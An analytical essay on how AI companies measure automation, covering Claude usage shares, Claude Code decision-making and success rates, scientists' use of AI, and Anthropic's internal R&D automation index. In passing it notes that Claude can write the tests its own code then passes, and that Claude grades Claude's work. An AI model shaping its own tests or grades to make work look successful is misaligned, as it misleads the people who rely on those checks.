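The first row differs slightly from Handa and colleagues' founding paper, which reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic later restated these figures as 56% and 41%, with a few per cent of conversations fitting none of the five modes.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time, at 49% to 47%. The older classifier put automation at 45% on the same data. That figure supports the claim that automation had risen since January, but probably not that it had overtaken augmentation. With automation at 45%, augmentation could be lower only if more than 10% of conversations fell into neither category, and in the published results 3.9% did.

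Three months later, augmentation was ahead again by seven points. Anthropic had suggested that the earlier rise in automation came from better models and users' growing confidence in delegating. It suggested that the reversal came from new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, which may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Both explanations are plausible, but if improvements to Claude can push the automation share either up or down, a change in the share is weak evidence about whether AI has become more capable of doing the work alone. Anthropic still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because the share was higher in November than in January, but it thought the August figure had overstated the speed of that trend.

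Augmentation on Claude.ai had reached 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land. That one-point rise is too small to interpret with confidence because the mix of users was also changing. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's breakdown by account age. Adding up the modes gives an automation share of 49.8% for users who had signed up in the previous six months and 41.5% for everyone else. If newer users' share of conversations rose from 50% to 70%, the overall automation share would rise by about 1.7 points even if nobody changed how they used Claude.

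Anthropic notes that the February sample coincided with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. These users should have raised the automation share, so existing users may have moved towards augmentation by more than one point. But some coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, which may have lowered the automation share.

The difference between newer and older accounts also contradicts Anthropic's 2025 suggestion that automated use might be typical of more experienced users. In the February data, users with older accounts were more likely to iterate with Claude and less likely to delegate outright. Anthropic can't yet say how much of this comes from learning and how much reflects differences between early adopters and later users. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that users gradually move from asking questions to handing over work, or that the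 automation share measures their progress.

The automation share also moves separately from autonomy, the 1-to-5 rating of how much users let Claude decide. Newer users had a directive share almost nine points higher than long-standing users, but the two groups' average autonomy scores were 3.42 and 3.40. Between November and February, autonomy and augmentation both rose slightly on Claude.ai. If autonomy and the automation share both measured delegation, this would mean that people were delegating more and less at the same time.

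The API figures are harder to interpret than the chat figures. Anthropic attributes the API's high automation share to businesses calling Claude from programs, which is surely part of the explanation. But task iteration takes several exchanges, and an API record contains only one, so a classifier has little chance of recognising iteration there. Some of the gap between the automation shares on the API (77%) and Claude.ai (49%) may therefore come from how Anthropic divides the data into records.

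The March 2026 report says that automation on the API "decreased sharply" in the February data, but its main text gives no figure. Its introduction says that augmentation on the API increased only slightly. Both statements can be true only if many more API records fitted none of the five modes, so one of them is probably loosely worded.

PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. Claude Code could explain this shift, since it had grown to a large share of the API sample and it splits a job into many small calls. A call from the middle of a job might ask Claude to check a file or revise a function after a failed test. A classifier could take this for validation or task iteration, even if the agent's software sent the request with no person involved. If so, the measured automation share fell because more of the work was going through an agent. Anthropic doesn't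 give this explanation, and testing it would require separate figures for Claude Code and the rest of the API.

The June 2026 report doesn't extend the series, since its main text gives no overall automation share for any surface. Anthropic instead used the measure to compare survey respondents. For example, women's automation share was 7.3 points, or 0.33 standard deviations, lower than men's in the same kinds of occupation, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between respondents. Some of that spread is noise, because Anthropic sampled at most 20 sessions per person, but people seem to differ by much more than the average has moved since January 2025.

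### Coding in April 2025

Anthropic's April 2025 study covered about 500,000 coding interactions from a single week, half from Claude.ai and half from Claude Code. Anthropic classed 79% of the Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. Both automated modes were more common in Claude Code (directive conversations by 16 percentage points, feedback loops by 14 or 15), and all three augmented modes were less common.

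The comparison was useful because both halves of the sample were about coding, so non-coding chats can't explain the gap. The gap may still reflect differences in who used each product or in the kind of coding they did. Claude Code was new, and Anthropic warned that its users were probably early adopters. Using a classifier, Anthropic estimated that 33% of Claude Code conversations were for startups, against about 13% on Claude.ai. The study also left out business plans and most API use. It is now mainly of historical interest, as a record of how the first users of one coding agent worked in spring 2025.

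Anthropic suggested at the time that, because so much AI development consists of writing software, better coding assistance might speed up breakthroughs in AI research and so lead to still better AI. It didn't test this in the study. It looked at what developers delegated, but not at whether they used the code, how good it was, or whether they got more done.

Anthropic also asked whether feedback loops would persist or give way to more complete automation. The 79% total wouldn't show such a shift, because it would stay the same even if every feedback loop became a directive session. The directive share, which was 44% for Claude Code in that study, is a better measure of how far people have dropped out of the work.

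### Moving one mode to the other side

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) reached a very different result with Anthropic's data. They report that 78.7% of observed interactions are augmentation and 21.3% are automation, and argue from this that AI mostly enhances human work instead of replacing it. But they count only directive interactions as automation. Feedback loops, at 32.5%, are the largest part of their augmentation figure, followed by learning at 29.9%.

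Under Anthropic's grouping, the 32.5% moves to the other side:

automation = 21.3 + 32.5 = 53.8%

augmentation = 78.7 − 32.5 = 46.2%

Counting feedback loops as automation instead of augmentation turns a large majority for augmentation into a small majority for automation, without changing the label on any conversation. Jadhav and Danve, who count them as augmentation, describe feedback loops as people iteratively refining AI outputs, which is close to Anthropic's definition of task iteration. Their grouping is defensible if the question is whether a person stayed involved. However, they also say that Anthropic's earlier research found about four times as much augmentation as automation, while the founding paper reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation, a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

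Weighting is a separate problem. Jadhav and Danve base the split on records for 3,364 tasks, each with its own breakdown by mode. The records may come from Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the public dataset behind the reports, whose March 2025 release includes a file of this kind. Calculating a share of all interactions from such records requires weighting each task by its number of conversations, which Jadhav and Danve don't mention doing.

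The weighting can make a big difference to the average automation share. In a sample of a million conversations, correcting software errors might account for 60,000 and a rare task for 60. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second are automated, the average is 35% when the two tasks count equally and just under 60% when each conversation counts equally.

Equal weighting could help explain why Jadhav and Danve's directive share, at 21.3%, is below every figure Anthropic has published for Claude.ai. But it doesn't obviously explain their feedback loop share, which is more than twice the 14% in Anthropic's first sample. Most feedback loops are about coding, and a few coding tasks account for many conversations, so counting all tasks equally should normally make feedback loops rarer. Something else in the calculation probably differs too. The 53.8% therefore shows how much the grouping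 matters, but it is a poor estimate of how much of Claude's use is automated.

Counting feedback loops as augmentation would also change Anthropic's own figures substantially, because the automation share would then equal the directive share. Claude Code's automation share would fall from 79% to 44%. On Claude.ai in August 2025, the automation share would have been 39%, and automation would not have come close to overtaking augmentation.

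Jadhav and Danve's grouping would also reverse a finding about software. In an appendix to the April 2025 study, Anthropic found that coding was more automated than everything else on Claude.ai. Coding's share of feedback loops was 18.3 percentage points higher and its share of directive conversations was 11.2 points lower, which makes it about 7 points more automated under Anthropic's grouping. Under Jadhav and Danve's, it would be about 11 points less automated.

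## What coding and scientific sessions show

The automation share gives each session a single label. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted who made which decisions within sessions, which is more relevant to research automation. Of the roughly 400,000 sessions, 56% were for writing, fixing or testing code or for orchestrating other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, such as deploying it, 14% for planning or exploring existing code, and 13% for data analysis and documents.

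### Who decides in a coding session

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning and execution. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The classifier then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

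When a researcher asks Claude Code to find out why a training run has become unstable, choosing to look at the learning rate first is a planning decision, and choosing which plotting commands to run is an execution decision. The researcher would still be directing the investigation if Claude's share of execution decisions rose from 80% to 100%, but she would mostly be watching if its share of planning decisions rose from 30% to 100%. Claude's share of planning decisions is therefore probably a better measure to track over time than the share of code it writes.

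The measure has weaknesses, though. It counts all decisions equally, so abandoning an experiment counts as much as choosing which of two small bugs to fix first. The classifier also processes only one transcript at a time. If a researcher asks Claude for a plan in the chat product and pastes it into Claude Code, the classifier attributes the plan to her and understates Claude's share. The sample also contains no sessions that run without a person, in which Claude presumably makes most of the decisions.

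### What expertise adds

Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

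A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and everything Claude does before it stops. In novice sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Experts therefore seem to get more than twice as many actions and more than five times as much text from each prompt.

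Other differences between the sessions account for much of that gap. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output per instruction. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions (1.09⁴) and 1.6 times the output (1.13⁴). This is still a sizeable difference, though it doesn't necessarily mean the work was better.

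### How Anthropic judges success

Anthropic can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so it judged success from the transcripts. In the looser measure, a classifier decides whether the user fully or partly achieved their goal. "Verified success" requires full success and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a matching commit (a saved change to the codebase), a passing test suite or explicit confirmation from the user. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28–33% of the time and at least partial success 91–92% of the time, compared with 15% and 77% for novices.

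The same data can support a Claude Code success rate of about 30% of sessions under a strict measure or about 90% under a looser one. The strict measure misses successes when users test the code themselves and close the window without comment. It may also count some failures as successes, because Claude can write the tests that its own code then passes. Managers had the highest rate of verified success among the large occupations, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

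Most of the gain from expertise comes between novice and intermediate. A background in programming matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, and the two groups had nearly the same rate of partial success. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for other users.

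Some of this apparent benefit of expertise may come from the method, because the expertise rating and the success verdict are both based on the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to verify specific things looks more expert, and those checks can also produce the passing tests that count as hard signals of success. Controlling for the type of task doesn't remove this overlap.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. Debugging may have fallen because Claude was leaving fewer bugs. But each session gets only one label, so if Claude got better at catching its own mistakes while building something, that debugging would be counted in the "building" sessions. New users with other kinds of jobs would also change the mix.

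### How long agents run on their own

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

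At about four turns a session, one turn in a thousand is roughly one every 250 sessions. The rise therefore reflects a small number of very ambitious uses, and everyone else may have seen almost no change. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible reasons, both changes in the mix of users and tasks: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

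Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so a better agent can have shorter turns. Turn length also doesn't show who is planning the work, since an agent can spend 45 minutes following a researcher's detailed instructions without deciding anything about what to investigate.

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's estimate measures task difficulty, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an agent might finish a five-hour human task in twenty minutes. The steady growth of the longest turns, without jumps at each new model, is somewhat better evidence. It suggests that something besides the models' abilities, perhaps trust, limited how much autonomy people gave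 them.

Experience changes how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. These trends are compatible, since someone who no longer approves every command in advance has more reason to step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

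### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the web version of *AI for scientific discovery* by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and six colleagues, covers programming and the rest of research work. Its 207,049 sessions consist of 128,914 from chat and Cowork, which Anthropic groups together as "Claude", and 78,135 from Claude Code.

박 (2026) explains the method to Korean developers in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. One classifier identified the scientific research sessions, and a second assigned each of them to a field and a task in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks that Althoff and Cristian Alamos built with the help of a language model. SciNet also contains estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task, so Anthropic could compare how often scientists use Claude for a task with how much of their research time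 it takes. The last column of the table comes from Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists, who ranked activities by their importance for research results.

| Activity | Estimated share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Rank in survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% | Below second |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | Below second |
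| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | Second |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | First |

Scientists used Claude relatively little for gathering data and generating ideas, the two activities that the survey ranked highest. Gathering data often involves physical work, such as running an experiment or seeing a patient. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic suggests that scientists may prefer to develop their own ideas, may think that AI isn't good at generating them yet, or may generate them in sessions that the classifier labels as something else. The third explanation is quite plausible, because each session is counted under only one task.

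Results also vary by product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers that entered beta in June 2026, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, about the same as their share of research time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that, in biology and biomedicine, Claude was highly autonomous in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions and 23.7% of ordinary Claude sessions. People may use the specialised product for different problems, so this difference doesn't show that the product made Claude more autonomous.

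Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 synthetic sessions. According to 박, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, or 64% after Anthropic removed sessions that still contained the wording of the correct label. The activities in the table are much broader than tasks, so their figures should be more accurate. Anthropic also repeated its main comparisons using only sessions classified with high confidence, and the correlations changed by at most 0.04. This is reassuring about random errors, but the check could miss systematic errors made with high confidence, such as always classifying a conversation about a new hypothesis as data analysis.

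People used Claude most for the research tasks AI is thought to do best. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), Anthropic ranked tasks by having a language model compare pairs of research steps and pick the one AI would handle better, then scoring the results much as chess federations rate players. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, had a share of Claude use about twice their share of research time, and a share of Claude Code use about four times as large as their share of research time. Hardly anyone used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures in a laboratory. The ranking relies on a language model's estimates of what AI can do, though here it matches how people used Claude.

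The study's most relevant figure for AI research automation is the one for AI and machine learning. By 박's account, the field has 1.2% of the world's researchers but 5.0% of the Claude sessions and 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions, which is more than twelve times its share of researchers. However, some of these sessions may come from students and start-up engineers who train models but aren't counted in the 1.2%. The figure also doesn't show how much of their work the AI researchers handed over to Claude.

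### Use, time and results

These data make it possible to separate three quantities that people often treat as one.

**Share of use** is the percentage of a product's records, such as sessions or messages, that belong to a given activity. Data analysis has a 48.1% share of use on Claude Code in the scientists' sample.

**Share of working time** is the percentage of people's working hours that the activity takes. The 27.6% for data analysis is a share of research time only. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on other work, such as teaching and reviewing, so data analysis takes about 10% of their total working time (0.276 × 0.366).

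**Share of the work that determines results** is how much the outcome depends on an activity. A machine learning researcher might spend an hour choosing which idea to test and two weeks writing and running the code. If the idea is bad, the two weeks may produce nothing of value, however well Claude wrote the code.

Anthropic's comparison of use with time is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it. Dividing one share by the other gives

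share of use ÷ share of research time = (sessions per hour of the activity) ÷ (sessions per hour of all research)

For data analysis on Claude, this ratio is 33.7 ÷ 27.6, or about 1.2, so an hour of analysis involves about 20% more sessions than an average hour of research. For ideas, it is about 0.6. Neither ratio measures how much of the activity AI performs. If every scientist used Claude ten times as often for everything, AI might be doing far more of the research, but both ratios would stay the same.

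The ratio can also change because of its denominator. Suppose Claude speeds up analysis, cutting it from 28% to 15% of research time, while scientists open as many sessions about it as before. The ratio would nearly double even though nobody used Claude more. The study couldn't detect such a change because SciNet's hours are model-assisted estimates, not a record of how scientists spent August and September 2026.

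The work that determines results is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic's survey is a reasonable start, but a ranking doesn't show how much more important the first activity is than the third. The respondents were also mainly AI users in the life and health sciences, while computer science alone accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. A biologist might rank data gathering near the top because experiments are slow and expensive, while a theoretical computer scientist might hardly do any. A better test is how finished research changes when people get more help with one part of it. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned to receive Claude Code started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers after six months.

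### The acceleration scenarios

Hermle and his colleagues also modelled how much AI could increase scientific output on a fixed research budget. 新智元 gives the main steps. Survey respondents rated AI's possible involvement in a task on a five-level scale, from none to full automation. In the model, these levels correspond to AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. Anthropic matched the levels to tasks using the ability ranking. If today's AI were universally adopted, it would take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

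The model then needs prices. It assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30 an hour, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. Replacing $95 of labour therefore costs $6. The results are multiples of current output:

| Scenario | Computer science | Statistics | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, adopted everywhere | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.41 (chemistry) |
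| AI takes over 75% of non-physical work | About 8 | About 7 | 2 to 3 |
| AI takes over all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

The highest figure is essentially a ratio of assumed prices, since 95 ÷ 6 is 15.8. If agents cost half as much, the ceiling would be about 32. Figures for the laboratory sciences are far lower because researchers there spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which AI does not take over in any scenario.

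As 新智元 describes it, this calculation does not use the number of sessions, so the 1.96 would be the same if scientists had used Claude twice as much in August and September. The sessions support one assumption behind the model, that people use AI more for tasks it does well, but they provide no evidence that computer scientists who use Claude produce nearly twice as much.

박 notes that Hermle and his colleagues present the results as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital adds that the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. 新智元 nevertheless reported that Claude increases the output of statistics by a factor of 2.02. The study also includes figures from 207,049 real sessions, which are easy to confuse with the scenario results.

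### What academics ask ChatGPT

OpenAI's study covers fewer people but follows each more closely. Liao and colleagues classified the scientific messages of 1,819 academics in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, and compared fields and age groups. 智东西 reports that reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%.

The finding that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas attracted the most attention. Scientists counted towards the 68% if they sent at least three such messages during the study. The average participant sent about 320 messages, so three is under 1% of the average. Asking ChatGPT about research ideas was therefore common, but it may have been only a small part of each scientist's use.

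In about 35% of messages about ideas, the scientist gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on, in about 36% the scientist asked it to improve an existing idea, and in about 23% the scientist asked it to propose the research question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose a question when they were exploring a direction, but usually brought their own question or idea once they were developing something specific. Claude Code users similarly make most, but not all, of the planning decisions.

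Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, on average. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have corrected some of the other answers outside ChatGPT. 许 reports that about 45% of the 251 participants in the accompanying survey said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI.

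Survey participants also estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as fast at work of the same quality, and that coding for their research would take nearly three times as long without it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the often-quoted 98% who expect AI to speed up discovery were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

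### Where the two studies of scientists differ

Writing makes up a fairly similar share of use in the two studies, at 32% of Claude sessions and 27% of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages. Both studies suggest that scientists still direct most of the work, at least in general-purpose products.

The two studies' figures on ideas, 4.2% and 68%, could both be true of the same group, because the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of people. If 100 scientists had 50 sessions each, and 68 of them used three sessions for ideas while the others used none, ideas would make up 204 of 5,000 sessions, or about 4%.

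The disagreement about reading is harder to resolve. Reading is one of the two largest activities in OpenAI's study, at 28%. In the table of Claude use, four other activities account for 81.4% of sessions, so reading can make up at most 18.6%. Differences between the categories probably explain at least part of the gap. Anthropic kept only core research tasks, while OpenAI's category includes learning, which Anthropic may have excluded in many cases. OpenAI's data also include messages in which scientists evaluated other people's manuscripts, and SciNet classifies reviewing as work outside research.

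The difference in units skews the comparison in the same direction. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts sessions, so twelve questions about a paper are twelve messages but may be only one session. An activity that involves a lot of back-and-forth therefore looks larger in OpenAI's data.

OpenAI also averages across people, whereas Anthropic pools all sessions. If one scientist sends 20 messages, all about reading, and another sends 980, all about code, reading averages 50% across the two people but makes up only 2% of their messages. Heavy users of coding agents therefore have much less influence on OpenAI's figures than on Anthropic's. These users may also be unusual among scientists. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% of the social scientists it surveyed early in the year had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

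The larger role of data analysis in Anthropic's study probably also reflects differences between the products. Reading and writing make up at least 55% of the average scientist's ChatGPT and Codex messages, so analysis can account for at most 45%, which is less than its share on Claude Code. But OpenAI combines chat and its coding agent in one figure, while Anthropic reports them separately. The samples also differ, because OpenAI's seven fields don't include medicine or the social sciences, and its participants had applied for free access. That selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported a similar pattern in January, before the academic plan existed, with writing the most common use among scientists and engineers and analysis and calculation the least common.

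Google's data don't settle the matter. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, which seems closer to Anthropic's result. But they removed educational conversations before counting, so they may have excluded much of what OpenAI calls reading and learning. Their survey also found that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as coding assistants. Most work with those specialised models would not appear in any of the three companies' chat records.

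Some of the remaining difference may be real, because people choose different products for different jobs. A scientist who reads papers with ChatGPT and analyses data with Claude Code could appear mainly as a reader in OpenAI's study and mainly as an analyst in Anthropic's.

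## How AI companies measure AI's share of their own research

Customer data leave out most of the work of building a frontier model, because the engineers who train the next Claude are neither consumers nor API customers. These engineers often get a model before customers do, and they can give it access to the company's computing clusters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a session that hardly any customer could produce. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes.

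Data on a company's other employees is a poor substitute for data on its researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, reports that agent use was growing faster among the company's researchers than in its other teams, so a company-wide average would probably understate how much the researchers rely on agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish statistics about their own research staff. The statistics cover the right people, but their units range from lines of code to hours of agent runtime, and each has its own problems.

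### Lines of code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. This figure counts lines merged to production and excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which included them. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed the 90% claim in October 2025, it took it to mean code that people commit to the relevant repositories. If a researcher has Claude write a 300-line plotting script, runs it once and deletes it, those lines count under the leaders' definition but not as code committed or merged.

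People probably write less than the 20% of lines that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the 20% also includes auto-generated code and other material that nobody typed. Anthropic calls its 80% figure for Claude conservative for both reasons.

Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The daily amount had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. (The introduction to the same post gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would include the start of the climb.) Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

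The share and the volume differ in what they count.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits, in per cent | Claude's share of merged code |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Claude's share of lines merged to production |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Code merged per engineer per day |

Claude's share of code becomes a poorer measure of change as it approaches 100%. If an engineer's average daily output in 2024 is set at 1 unit, it was 8 units in the second quarter of 2026. Claude's share was then 80%, which leaves 1.6 units not attributed to Claude. That is more than an engineer's entire output in 2024, when Claude wrote almost nothing. Engineers were hardly typing more than before, so a good part of the 1.6 is probably auto-generated code or code by Claude that the system missed. If total output then doubled to 16 units and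 the unattributed part stayed at 1.6, Claude would be writing more than twice as much code, but its share would rise only from 80% to 90%.

### A task list for AI research

An engineer who decides to stop a failing training run may save a lot of computing time without changing any code. To measure AI's part in decisions like this, a company needs a list of everything its researchers do.

O\*NET has no suitable list of tasks for AI R&D. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, looks at the closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists". O\*NET gives it 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

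Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch's proposal, drew up a list of more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming. They grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle:

- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
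- **Run** training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the deployed models working.
- **Analyse** experiments, models and outside work.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

Each category is divided into subcategories. "Run", for example, has separate ones for watching training runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. When Denain and his colleagues were unsure whether to split a task, they asked whether AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also made finer distinctions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

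They considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, with separate branches for initial training, later training and so on, but "writing code for experiments" would have appeared in every branch.

Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Anthropic later adopted this scale and labelled the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
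|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
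| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings in the June proposal are the three researchers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. They also note that the list describes how people do AI research now. AI systems might make progress by other routes, or might not need some of the tasks. For example, they may not need to write a memo summarising the main findings if they can share results with each other in other ways. An index built on today's list could then stay below 100% because of tasks that no longer matter, or could miss new kinds of work.

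### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied the scale to its own staff in September 2026. The index is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others cover the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic published them days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on slowing down. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the public needs to know more of what the labs know.

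The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the main steps of the index.

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, with broad kinds of work at the top and 378 specific tasks at the finest level.
3. A Claude model investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much of the work AI does.
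4. A separate Claude model graded the level of automation from AL0 to AL5.

Drawing tasks from records makes the list much longer than Epoch's and ties it to work that staff actually did. But some work leaves few records. A researcher who spends an afternoon at a whiteboard and drops an idea may write nothing down, while a broken training job can produce dozens of messages. The sample may underrepresent the thinking that people still do themselves, which would raise the measured level of automation.

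The index grades tasks instead of conversations, so the investigating model can use evidence from outside any single transcript, such as a Slack discussion about who chose the experiment. A separate model does the grading, so the grader isn't assessing its own investigation. However, Claude is still grading work that Claude did, which could bias the grades.

The grader found that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In August, more than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR inside access for a separate assessment in the autumn, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)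 notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but an index with a threshold can jump when the underlying change is small. Suppose a quarter of the work in February was near the top of AL3, because Claude did almost all of it but needed one instruction halfway through. If a slightly better model no longer needed that instruction, this work would move to AL4, and the share that Claude leads would go from about zero to 25%. Another jump seems possible, because at least 64% of the work in August (90 minus 26) was at AL3, one level below "leads".

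The comparison with February also depends on the list of tasks. If the February grades use a list drawn from July's records, they leave out work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July. The list would also include work that agents made possible in the meantime, even if nobody at Anthropic was doing it in February.

Under Epoch's definition, AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request. Claude leads the debugging of a training script, for example, if an engineer asks it to fix the script and then approves the fix. Wheatley, however, describes the step from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. Claude would be setting research directions only if it led the tasks under "Decide", and we can't tell from the total of 26% whether it leads any of those.

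### How weights change the index

The 26% is a share of work, so it depends on how much each task counts. If each of the 378 finest-level tasks counted equally, 26% would mean that Claude leads about 98 of them. Weighting each task by how often it came up among the 15,000 samples (about 40 times on average) could produce a different share from the same grades. Claude's share would be 52% if the 98 tasks were frequent ones, such as restarting failed runs, with 80 samples each, and 13% if they were rare ones with 20 samples each.

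Weighting jobs by the hours people now spend on them, rather than by frequency, would make an index misleadingly low in a lab that had automated a great deal, because a job loses most of its weight once Claude takes it over. For example, suppose a team has ten jobs that each used to take a researcher ten hours, and Claude now leads five of them with one hour of supervision each. Claude leads 50% of the work by number of jobs, but only 9% by hours (5 out of 55).

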